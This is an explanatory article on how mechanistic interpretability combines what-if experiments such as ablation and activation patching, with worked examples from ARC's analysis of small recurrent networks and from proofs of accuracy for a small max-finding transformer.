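# How far scenario-by-scenario analyses explain the behaviour of large sequence models

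## What-if analysis of a sequence model and how findings are combined

A sequence model is a program that reads or writes a series of items in order. The best known are the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which predict how a text continues. A model acquires the procedure it follows through training, which adjusts up to billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good, so no person writes that procedure. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover it from the model's internals.

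Much of the evidence in this field comes from what-if scenarios. An analyst runs the model, runs it again with a single thing changed, and compares the two outputs. Each comparison yields one small fact, such as that the answer depends on a certain word, or that it stays the same when a certain part is removed. Researchers combine many such facts into an explanation of a behaviour. The quality of the explanation depends on both the comparisons and the rule for combining them, so findings that are individually correct can still produce a wrong explanation.

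### From tokens to a prediction

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for the token at each position in the text. A stack of layers revises these vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which is a small neural network.

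An attention head moves information between positions. It derives a query, a key and a value vector from each position. The product of one position's query with another position's key gives a raw weight. A function called softmax scales these weights to sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. In a language model, the weights cover only the current token and those before it. An MLP block processes one position at a time. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as mainly routing and combining information, and MLP blocks as often transforming it or retrieving facts.

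Heads and MLP blocks do not overwrite the vector at a position. They read it and add something to it. This running sum is the residual stream, and after L layers it equals

h(L) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(L) + m(L)]

where h(0) is the starting vector, a(k) the combined output of the heads in layer k, and m(k) the output of that layer's MLP block. The model converts the final vector at the last position into one number per token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

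The terms in the sum add up exactly to the prediction, apart from a rescaling step that the formula omits. They are not independent, though, because every layer computes its output from the running total so far, so removing an early head changes what the later ones add.

A recurrent network reads one item at a time and uses each to update a single hidden state of fixed size. It cannot look back at earlier positions, so this state must hold everything the network retains about the sequence. An analyst therefore tracks how the state changes from step to step, as Jeffrey Elman did in 1991 for a network that read sentences word by word. Barez and colleagues count his study among the precursors of the field.

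### Where an analyst can intervene

The easiest intervention is to change the input, for example by swapping one word, and see whether the output changes. This needs no access to the model's internals, and it shows what the output depends on but not how the model computes it.

Intervening on a model's internal state helps show how it gets from input to output. One such intervention, ablation, removes a part by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most parts. Both methods remove everything the part carried, including information irrelevant to the question being studied.

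Activation patching is more selective. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts and three runs. In the first run, the analyst gives the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and saves the internal values. In the second, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the value at one layer and position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", copying that value was enough to cause the shift. If the output does not change, *PatchLens* concludes that the relevant information was elsewhere. This does not follow, because the copied value may matter only in combination with a second value that the analyst did not copy.

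The results of patching depend on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that copying values from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark, while copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates the parts that register the language. The results also depend on the direction of copying. Copying from an altered run into the ordinary one, which they call noising, tests whether a value was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies from the ordinary run into the altered one and tests whether the value is enough to restore the behaviour.

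Counterfactual probing starts with a probe, a simple classifier that an analyst trains to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, the analyst edits the internal state until it indicates a different property, or none, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) suggests that such edits at a single layer may still miss information that matters at earlier layers or takes over at later ones, but leaves the question open.

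The remaining place to intervene is the text the model has already written. Every generated token becomes input for the next one, so an analyst can stop the model midway, delete or replace a sentence, and let it continue. Because the program usually picks tokens with some randomness, a fair comparison needs several continuations of each version. These edits let the analyst study behaviour that unfolds over many tokens, which the internal methods mostly do not address. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of one specific token, and that behaviour over many tokens remains hard to analyse.

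### Measuring one effect

To put a size on a what-if, the analyst chooses a score y for the output. Write x for the input, c for the internal value under study and c′ for its replacement. The effect of the change is

E(c) = y(x) − y(x with c replaced by c′)

With this sign convention, a positive effect means the change lowered the score. Causality researchers call this quantity an indirect effect because it measures influence that passes through c. For the Colosseum prompt, a natural score is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". If the ordinary run scores 5 and the patched run scores 1, the effect is 4. The same subtraction applies to a change in the input or the written text, with the edited word or sentence in place of c.

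*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared scores and patching methods on models of up to 6 billion weights and found that the choice could change the interpretation. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences as the score because parts of a transformer write additively into the residual stream. They warn that the same gain of 2 logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is cruder still, since it changes only when the model's answer does.

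An effect on one input supports a local explanation, which covers only that input, whereas a global explanation covers all inputs of a stated kind. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes explaining particular outputs from explaining the whole model. Researchers usually move from local to global explanations by averaging effects over a set of inputs, but this can hide opposing effects. A part that raises the score by 10 on half the inputs and lowers it by 10 on the rest has an average effect of zero.

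### Rules for combining findings

The simplest rule is to add up the effects of removing each part alone and compare the sum with the effect of removing all the parts together. This works when the parts act separately. Heimersheim and Nanda report that most patching effects are additive when the score is in logits.

Another approach collects the parts that matter into a circuit, a subset of the model's parts and connections thought to carry out the behaviour. When different inputs yield different circuits, the analyst can keep every part that occurs in any of them (the union) or only those that occur in all (the intersection). If one input needs parts A and B and another needs B and C, the union is A, B and C, which is more than either input needs. The intersection is B, which may not be enough for either. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, keep the parts found in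 at least a chosen share of the single-input circuits. A share of 100% gives the intersection, and lowering it moves the result towards the union.

Circuits also chain findings together, which can mislead because A may affect B, and B the output, without A affecting the output. Mueller borrows an example from philosophy in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

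Analysts judge a circuit first by its faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour on a stated measure. One such measure is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the model disagree, which Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call circuit error in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a test of completeness, which checks whether the behaviour collapses when the circuit is removed from the model. If it does not, something outside the circuit can also produce the behaviour. Coverage is a separate criterion, the share of inputs or of the model's computation that the explanation accounts for. A circuit can be almost perfectly faithful on sentences of one template while covering only a small fraction of the model's inputs.

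Grouping is a compromise between explaining each input separately and giving one explanation for all inputs. The analyst sorts inputs by the pattern of their effects and explains each group. Inputs that fit no group remain unexplained, as does the variation within groups.

The strictest rule for combining findings is proof by cases. The analyst divides every possible input of a stated kind into cases, proves a minimum score for each, and combines the minimums. If 600 of 1,000 possible inputs belong to a case with proven accuracy of at least 99%, 300 to a case with at least 90%, and the last 100 have no proof at all, then the model gets at least 594 + 270 + 0 = 864 right. Unexamined inputs cannot lower that figure, but it may be far below the number the model actually gets right, because whatever the analyst cannot prove counts as failure.

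### When two parts interact

In this example, a model scores 100 points on a question, and removing two of its parts, A and B, together brings the score to zero. The table shows the effect of each removal in points lost. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the two single effects.

| How the answer depends on A and B | Remove A | Remove B | Sum of single effects | Remove both | Interaction |
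|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one suffices (OR) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| The answer requires both (AND) | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | −100 |
| Each contributes half | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Every measurement in the table is correct, but an analyst who tests one part at a time draws the wrong conclusion in both cases. In the OR case, the analyst concludes that neither part matters, although the two together account for the whole answer. In the AND case, the analyst credits the two parts with a total of 200 points out of 100.

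A model can compute both OR and AND with ReLU, a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. For inputs x and y of 0 or 1, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives the OR formula 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), which equals 1 when at least one input is 1. The corresponding AND is ReLU(x + y − 1). None of the paper's three automatic circuit-finding methods identified both inputs in a one-layer transformer with such an OR between two heads.

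In larger models, adding up the effects of separate ablations can overstate or understate the effect of a joint one. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated groups of attention heads, including five that attend strongly to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the four models where removing these five alone mattered, the effects of removing them and of removing the rest of their group added up to well over the effect of removing the whole group. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports the opposite error in Qwen-VL 7B, a model that reads images as well as text, where 21 heads promote an answer from stored knowledge. In 85.5% of the examples whose answer flipped when all 21 were removed, no single head's removal was enough to flip it.

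That figure depends heavily on the score, however. A flip is all or nothing, but removing one head still cut the stored answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. Many small, roughly additive contributions will look redundant to anyone who counts flips. Mueller argued in 2024 that causes in neural networks are often additive rather than truly redundant, and that no one had yet shown a group of parts in a large language model that were all active at once and each sufficient alone. Researchers had by then documented backup parts, which do little until another part fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original part looked less than a third as important as it was.

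Noising exposes both members of an AND pair but can miss an OR pair, because the intact member is enough to preserve the answer. Denoising exposes the OR pair but can miss the AND pair, so it helps to use both. Chen and colleagues combine the two to sort the connections inside GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, into AND, OR and additive types. When they removed one or two connections into the same part, removing a second did little further damage in the AND type, removing only one did little damage in the OR type, and removing two did far more damage than removing one in the additive type. The additive connections also contributed more to the output than the others. Circuits found with both methods were more complete than circuits found with noising alone, but no more faithful, so an analyst who checks only faithfulness would not notice what noising alone had missed.

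### Where the remainder comes from

The remainder is whatever behaviour or computation stays unexplained after the analyst has combined all the findings. One source of it is interaction between parts. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) write the joint effect of removing any set of parts as an exact sum of the single effects and an interaction term for every pair, every triple, and so on. For n parts, the sum has 2ⁿ − 1 terms. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which gives 10,296 pairs and more than 10⁴³ possible subsets. Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring single parts in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a part that does nothing. They therefore remove a known set of parts and then measure every other part again, which captures all interactions with that set in one sweep. This requires the analyst to know which set to remove.

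Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results are specific to the prompts used, so inputs that nobody examined remain a gap. Even for the prompts used, patching reveals only what differs between the two being compared. For example, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds parts of the model that handle the person. It misses the parts that establish that the answer is a country, because these do the same work in both runs, and adding more scenarios of the same kind will not reveal them.

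Finally, several explanations may fit the same data. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. They found many circuits that reproduced its behaviour without error, individual circuits with several valid interpretations, and two different algorithms that perfectly matched the network's internal states under intervention. This toy network was not a sequence model, but larger networks have more subsets of components to choose from, and analysts of large models cannot list all the competing explanations. Explanations that predict equally well may be equally useful to someone who only wants to predict or steer the model. But someone who wants to know which procedure the network actually runs needs a reason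 beyond a perfect score to choose between explanations that all have one.

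## A recurrent network that finds the second-largest number

An analyst can check every case in a network with ten parameters and leave nothing unexplained. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC spent longest on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. It analysed three of these, with 10, 32 and 432 parameters. It considers the smallest fully understood, but not the largest.

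### The network and a version built by hand

For a list of numbers x₀, x₁, …, the network computes its hidden state h, which has one entry per neuron, and its logits as follows:

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W hₜ + u xₜ)

logits = V hₙ

The vector u holds the weights from the input to the neurons, W the weights from the neurons at one step to those at the next, and V the weights from the final hidden state to the n logits, one for each position. The network's answer is the position with the largest logit. A network with k neurons and n inputs has k + k² + nk parameters. Two neurons and two inputs give 10, four neurons and three inputs give 32, and sixteen neurons and ten inputs give 432.

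With two inputs, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC found a setting of the ten weights that always gets this right. One neuron, "up", reads the input with weight +1, and the other, "down", reads it with weight −1. Each neuron feeds into itself at the next step with weight −1 and into the other with weight +1. The logit for position 0 is up minus down, and the logit for position 1 is down minus up.

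| | Input (1, 3) | Input (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ (up, down) | ReLU(1, −1) = (1, 0) | ReLU(3, −3) = (3, 0) |
| Step 2 before ReLU | (−1 + 3, 1 − 3) = (2, −2) | (−3 + 1, 3 − 1) = (−2, 2) |
| h₂ (up, down) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Logits | (2, −2) | (−2, 2) |
| Answer | position 0, which holds the 1 | position 1, which holds the 1 |

For any pair of numbers, the up neuron ends with x₁ − x₀ if that is positive, the down neuron ends with x₀ − x₁ if that is positive, and the logits are (x₁ − x₀, x₀ − x₁). The network needs both neurons because ReLU sets the up neuron to zero when the first input is negative, so only the down neuron retains that input.

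### Six regions in the trained network

Training arrived at nearly the same solution. On pairs of numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, the trained network makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC first rescaled the neurons so that the input weights became exactly +1 and −1, which does not change the logits. The two neurons then follow the rules

up(next) = ReLU(−a·up + b·down + x)

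down(next) = ReLU(c·up − d·down − x)

where a and d lie between 0 and 1, and b and c are at least 1. In the hand-built version all four equal 1.

As long as the same neurons are active (have values above zero), the whole network reduces to one linear formula. The possible patterns of active neurons therefore divide the inputs into six regions, which are the scenarios in this analysis. In each region, the answer depends on the sign of Δ, the logit for position 1 minus the logit for position 0. Δ should be positive when x₀ is the larger number. Working through the two steps gives the formulas below, where P and Q are positive numbers that come from the output weights.

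| First input | Second input | Active at step 2 | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ > 0 | x₁ > c·x₀ | up | P(a·x₀ − x₁) |
| x₀ > 0 | between a·x₀ and c·x₀ | both | (aP + cQ)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ |
| x₀ > 0 | x₁ < a·x₀ | down | Q(c·x₀ − x₁) |
| x₀ < 0 | x₁ > d·x₀ | up | P(b·x₀ − x₁) |
| x₀ < 0 | between b·x₀ and d·x₀ | both | (bP + dQ)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ |
| x₀ < 0 | x₁ < b·x₀ | down | Q(d·x₀ − x₁) |

The network is always correct in the four regions where only one neuron is active. In the top row, for example, x₁ exceeds c·x₀. Since c is at least 1 and a is at most 1, x₁ also exceeds x₀ and a·x₀. Δ is therefore negative, and the network correctly picks position 0.

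The network can make mistakes only where both neurons are active, in two regions that straddle the line x₀ = x₁. It would make none there if the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ were equal, and ARC found that they agree to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network's dividing line is therefore slightly tilted, and the network errs on pairs in the two thin wedges between that line and the true one. Each wedge has an angle of about half of 1/2,048 of a radian. Together they span 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π in a full circle, or 1 part in 12,868. A pair of independent normal numbers is equally likely to point in any direction, so this fraction is also the predicted error rate, which agrees with the measured one.

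The regions cover every input and do not overlap, so their error rates add up without the interaction terms that complicate ablation.

### Two tests of an explanation

ARC calls a calculation like this a mechanistic estimate, because it deduces the model's performance from the model's structure, whereas sampling infers it from examples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a model whose known structure suggests an average output of 0, but which outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling gives an average of 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, because nothing in the known structure implies that the untried inputs behave like the tried ones. If the model always outputs 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but the mechanistic estimator needs that explanation as an input before it can produce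 an estimate of 1.

A mechanistic estimate can also be poor. For example, anyone could estimate without any analysis that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time. ARC therefore uses two tests of quality.

One test of a mechanistic estimate is whether its squared error is at least as low as that of sampling with the same amount of computation. Running a network of accuracy p on N random inputs estimates p with an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N. The wedge calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time, and 10,000 runs would typically measure that to within about 0.2 percentage points. An explanation that takes as much computation as those runs must be at least as accurate. A single estimate might be that accurate by luck, so ARC suggests adding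 noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over the altered networks.

ARC conjectures that passing this test is always possible, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Under the principle, every architecture has a mechanistic estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation about as long as the weights or shorter. Given that explanation, the estimator matches sampling at any computing budget. On its own, this condition would allow an explanation that simply contains the answer. To prevent this, ARC fixes the explanation first and then tests the estimator on randomly chosen questions about the same model.

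The other test, surprise accounting, dates from 2024. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines it as the sum of two surprises, measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The first is the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning everything in it that happened to work out for no stated reason. The second is the surprise that remains in the behaviour once the explanation is known. ARC compares the first to the length of a proof and the second to the tightness of the bound it proves.

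Its worked example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE in all 256 possible cases. Without an explanation, predicting every output is like calling 256 coin tosses correctly, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which is TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, adds 1 bit for the observation but lowers the total to about 107. Checking all the gates shows that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so the output must be TRUE. Those checks take 23 bits and leave no surprise in the behaviour.

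By this test, an analyst fully understands a model when the total surprise is no greater than the optimisation, also measured in bits, that went into selecting the model. For the 10-parameter network, ARC counts 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of a, b, c and d is above or below 1. It adds 4 bits for checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four error-free regions, and 11 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in each of the other two. The total is 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the optimisation that training applied.

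That count is partly a matter of judgement. In each of the four error-free regions, the ratio between the coefficients is a, b, c or d. Knowing which of these exceed 1 determines which coefficient is larger, so the total could equally be 36. ARC also did not measure the optimisation independently. In the comments on *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, an ARC researcher conceded that much of the accounting remained "somewhat ambiguous or informal". The comparison with sampling does not require deciding what to count.

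### Why checking every region stops working

Each additional input adds a step, and at each step the boundaries where neurons switch between active and inactive cut through the existing regions. In the two-neuron network, the first step creates two regions and the second splits each of them into three. If the number of regions only tripled at every later step, a list of ten numbers would produce 2 × 3⁹ = 39,366 regions. A network with 16 neurons has 65,536 possible activity patterns at each step, although many may never occur. ARC expects the number of regions to grow exponentially with depth, which in a recurrent network is the number of steps.

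A region-by-region explanation then fails both tests. Checking each region uses at least about one bit, but the optimisation that selected the model cannot exceed the number of bits in its weights, which is 13,824 if each of the 432 weights takes up 32 bits. The computation grows just as fast, and running the network on random inputs would give a good estimate of its accuracy well before an analyst had checked every region.

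For the 32-parameter network, which reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC already considered checking every region inadequate. It used approximate symmetries in the network to reduce both the computation and the surprise. It produced two estimates of the accuracy, which use different amounts of computation and roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC believes it "more-or-less" has a full understanding of this network but is less sure than for the smallest one. It also used the analysis to build an improved network by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

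### Five neurons out of sixteen

For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for neurons that compute something recognisable. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other neurons, and their values n₂ and n₄ approximately follow the rules

n₂(next) = n₂ + n₄

n₄(next) = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

If the network reads 2, 5 and 3, the pair (n₂, n₄) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 2), then (2, 3), then (5, 0). The sum of the pair is the largest number so far, or zero if all have been negative, and n₄ is the amount by which the newest number raised that sum.

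Neuron 7 uses this pair to compute how far the newest number falls below the maximum. In the example, this gap is 2. Neuron 6 computes the same gap but leaves the number just before the newest out of the maximum. Without the 5, the maximum is 3, so neuron 6 holds zero. Neuron 1 leaves out the number one place further back. These leave-one-out maxima suit the task because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest, while leaving out any other number keeps the maximum the same.

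ARC used the idea to build a network by hand in which 22 neurons compute all ten leave-one-out maxima. It is right 99% of the time, more often than the trained network, but it does not describe how the trained network works. The trained network has only 16 neurons, and ARC could not match most of them to neurons in the hand-built one. Most of the 11 neurons outside the analysis have dense connections. The formulas for the other five are approximations, and their errors are more significant for the more complex neurons. ARC's account of these five neurons is persuasive, but ARC cannot yet use it to estimate adequately how often the trained network is right.

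### Attempts since January 2026

ARC ended the post with a challenge to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as efficiently as sampling does. Some readers replied with their own analyses. One closely fitted the activity of four neurons with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, but had not looked at ten of the others.

Another reader, Martin Keane, grouped the neurons by their behaviour and connections, and found that removing almost any of them greatly reduced the network's accuracy. The neurons that ARC could not interpret therefore contribute to that accuracy. Setting all but the two largest inputs to zero raised it to 100%. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step and combined the steps into one linear formula for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. Ten positions give 90 such pairs, far fewer cases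 than checking every region would involve. But the formulas take only the two largest numbers as input, and the network makes no mistakes on such inputs, so they cannot explain why it gets 4.7% of ordinary lists wrong. The other eight numbers must play a part in those errors. None of these analyses derives the network's accuracy from its weights, which is what the challenge requires.

ARC has concentrated on networks with random weights, as a first step towards trained ones. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of a random MLP without running it on any input. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates summary statistics, such as means and covariances, layer by layer. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, on MLPs with four hidden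 layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the error of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. The method does not carry over to trained networks, because it tracks only the simplest departures from a normal distribution, and training can make more complex ones important.

The method also breaks down as networks get deeper. To find improvements, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge in 2026, in which contestants estimate the average outputs of random MLPs within a computing budget. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the networks in the current round have 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, and submissions close on 17 October 2026. Even a very good entry would not solve the 432-parameter network, which is both trained and recurrent. ARC expects random recurrent networks,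 which reuse their weights at every step and can develop more interesting structure by chance as a result, to be much harder than random MLPs.

Contestants may use any method, although ARC strongly expects the best ones to avoid black-box sampling. One entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), reports a score 4.2 times better than the sampling reference on 50 networks from the previous round. Its method runs every network on the same set of carefully spaced test points. This beats random sampling without explaining anything about the network's structure, so a good score alone is not evidence of understanding. The matching sampling principle excludes such methods by requiring the estimate to be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined.

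### Whether the test is too strict

It is also doubtful that understanding requires matching sampling. Someone who knows what neurons 2 and 4 compute can predict how they will respond to the next number, but this knowledge doesn't count in the test unless it improves an estimate of the accuracy. Sampling is also hard to beat on such a small network, since one run of the 432-parameter model takes only about 3,000 multiplications. Most interpretability researchers want explanations that people can understand, whereas ARC would accept one as long and incomprehensible as the network, provided an algorithm can use it. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, a mostly sympathetic guide for non-specialists, welcomes the clear metric, but its author is "not fully on-board" with redefining explanation in this way.

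ARC replies that matching sampling is generally easier than its other test, full understanding in the sense of surprise accounting. It also argues that an estimator with a complete account of a network's structure should do no worse than sampling, which ignores that structure. If it does worse, the account must have left out something that affects the output.

ARC wants to use the estimates to measure the risk of failures too rare to show up in testing. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure the combined risk, but someone who knew the events were independent could measure each separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results. Here the structural knowledge is a rule for combining findings, and an error in it, such as an overlooked connection between the events,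 could make the estimate wrong by many orders of magnitude.

This is a good defence of the test when someone claims to have explained a whole network. It is weaker when someone only wants to know how the network keeps track of a maximum, because the account of five neurons may be enough for that. An ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity in 2026, argues that analysing a model one neuron at a time would miss dangerous behaviour that arises from how the neurons interact. The researcher also admits that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case in which it must identify a network's structure and use it in an estimate, and writes that continued failure on simple examples "will be a huge red flag".

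## A small transformer that picks the largest number, and proof by cases

ARC uses estimates in place of formal proof, but it also funded a project that tested how far proof can go. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. They treat an explanation as a way to reason about fewer cases. Guaranteeing a model's accuracy without knowing anything about it requires running it on every input, but someone who knows how it works may be able to prove that a small number of cases settles all the others. The length of the proof measures how far the explanation compresses the model's behaviour, and the gap between the proven minimum and the true accuracy measures what the compression lost.

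### How the model finds the maximum

The task, Max-of-K, is to read K whole numbers and output the largest. In the main experiments K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists. Gross and colleagues chose four because it was the longest list length at which they could feasibly run the model on every input. The model is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP blocks. They trained it 151 times from different random seeds, each time on 384,000 random lists, and the resulting models average 99.92% accuracy over all possible lists.

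Such a model is simple enough to write as a single sum. For a list t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄, the logits are

logits = w₁[C(t₁) + P(1)] + … + w₄[C(t₄) + P(4)] + D(t₄)

Here wᵢ is the attention weight on position i, and C(tᵢ) is the head's contribution to the 64 logits when it attends to the number tᵢ. P(i) is a contribution that depends only on the position, and D(t₄) is the last number's direct contribution, which bypasses the head. The model outputs its answer at the last position, so the last number supplies the query that helps set the weights.

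Gross and colleagues worked out from the trained weights that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score before softmax by about 1.24 on average, almost regardless of which number comes last in the list. After softmax, a number therefore gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller. Attending to a number puts its own logit about 22 above the others on average. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of lists. Removing the influence of position on attention left the accuracy essentially unchanged.

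These averages indicate which lists are hard. In the list 3, 9, 8, 5, the 9 gets about 77% of the attention and the 8 about 22%, so the logit for 9 is about 12 above the logit for 8. In the list 9, 8, 8, 8, the 9 gets 53% and the three 8s together get 47%, so the lead is only about 1.5. The entries of D average 2.5 in size, which is large enough that they could change the answer when the lead is this small.

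### What counts as a proof

Each proof consists of a theorem and a computation. The theorem, which Gross and colleagues prove by hand, states that a certain program never outputs more than the model's true accuracy, whatever the model's weights. The computation runs that program on the weights of one trained model. Because the theorem is short and the same for every model, they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation. With this method, a wrong explanation can produce a low guarantee but not a false one, whereas a wrong circuit can score well on the inputs an analyst happened to test. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues leave the effect of a computer's rounding to future work.

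The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16,777,216 lists and counts the correct answers. Its bound is exact, but it treats every input as a separate case and requires no understanding of the model. At the other extreme, a trivial proof examines nothing and shows only that accuracy is between 0% and 100%. Gross and colleagues tested 102 strategies: brute force, an intermediate "cubic" proof, and 100 variants of a shorter one.

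Whatever the analyst leaves unexplained must take the value that would hurt the accuracy most, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation.

### The cubic proof step by step

The cubic proof is named for its number of cases, which grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It uses only two facts, that the logits split into the sum above and that position hardly matters. A vocabulary of four numbers, 0 to 3, is enough to show how it works.

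The analyst groups the 256 possible lists by their largest number, their last number, and how many of the first three numbers are smaller than the largest. In one group, the largest number is 3, the last is 1, and two of the first three numbers are smaller than 3. This group has 27 lists, because the 3 can be in any of three positions and each of the two smaller numbers can be 0, 1 or 2.

Within the group, the analyst needs to check only lists in which those two smaller numbers are equal. The model gets the list 3, 2, 0, 1 right if, for every wrong answer, the logit for that answer minus the logit for 3 is negative. Gross and colleagues prove that, for each wrong answer, the attention head's contribution to this difference lies between its contributions for 3, 2, 2, 1 and 3, 0, 0, 1. The direct contribution D is the same in all three lists because they end in the same number. If the model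 gets both of the simpler lists right, it must therefore get the mixed one right. Three checks, with 0, 1 and 2 as the repeated number, can settle all 27 lists.

The analyst also doesn't have to check every order. Each check covers two extremes, with the smaller numbers in either the positions that get the most attention or those that get the least. It then adds the most harmful contribution P of any position, even if no real list combines that contribution with that order. If a case passes, the model gets it right in every order, but this precaution means the check can also fail lists that the model gets right.

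Suppose n of the possible smaller numbers pass. In a group with c smaller numbers among the first three, the proof certifies (3 choose c) × nᶜ lists. In the example, c is 2, so if 0, 1 and 2 all pass, the proof certifies 3 × 3² = 27 lists. If 2 fails, it certifies 3 × 2² = 12, and the other 15 count as wrong. Adding up the certified lists in all groups and dividing by 256 gives the lower bound on accuracy.

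| Largest number | Possible lists | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 15 | 7 |
| 2 | 65 | 17 |
| 3 | 175 | 31 |
| Total | 256 | 56 |

With the full vocabulary of 64, counting the same way gives 178,816 checks for 16,777,216 lists. The gap grows as lists get longer, because each extra number multiplies the possible lists by 64 but adds only a fixed number of checks.

Every check uses the attention weights that the model would compute for that case. A cruder proof could instead assume that all the weight falls on the worst item, since that is when a weighted average is at its worst. It would then have to cover a model that gives no attention to the largest number, so its bound would be 0%.

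### The price of a shorter proof

The table gives averages over the 151 models. The unexplained values are the numbers an analyst would still have to measure to describe a model's behaviour completely. For brute force, these are the 64 logits for each of the 16,777,216 lists, or 2³⁰ values in total.

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained values | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
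| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 2²² | 2¹² | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 2¹² | 31.6% |

The cubic proof takes about a four-millionth of the computation of brute force and fails to certify fewer than 5% of lists. The computation falls by much more than the number of cases because the program also computes the model's matrices once and reuses them. The models are wrong on only 0.08% of lists, so they get nearly all of the uncertified lists right.

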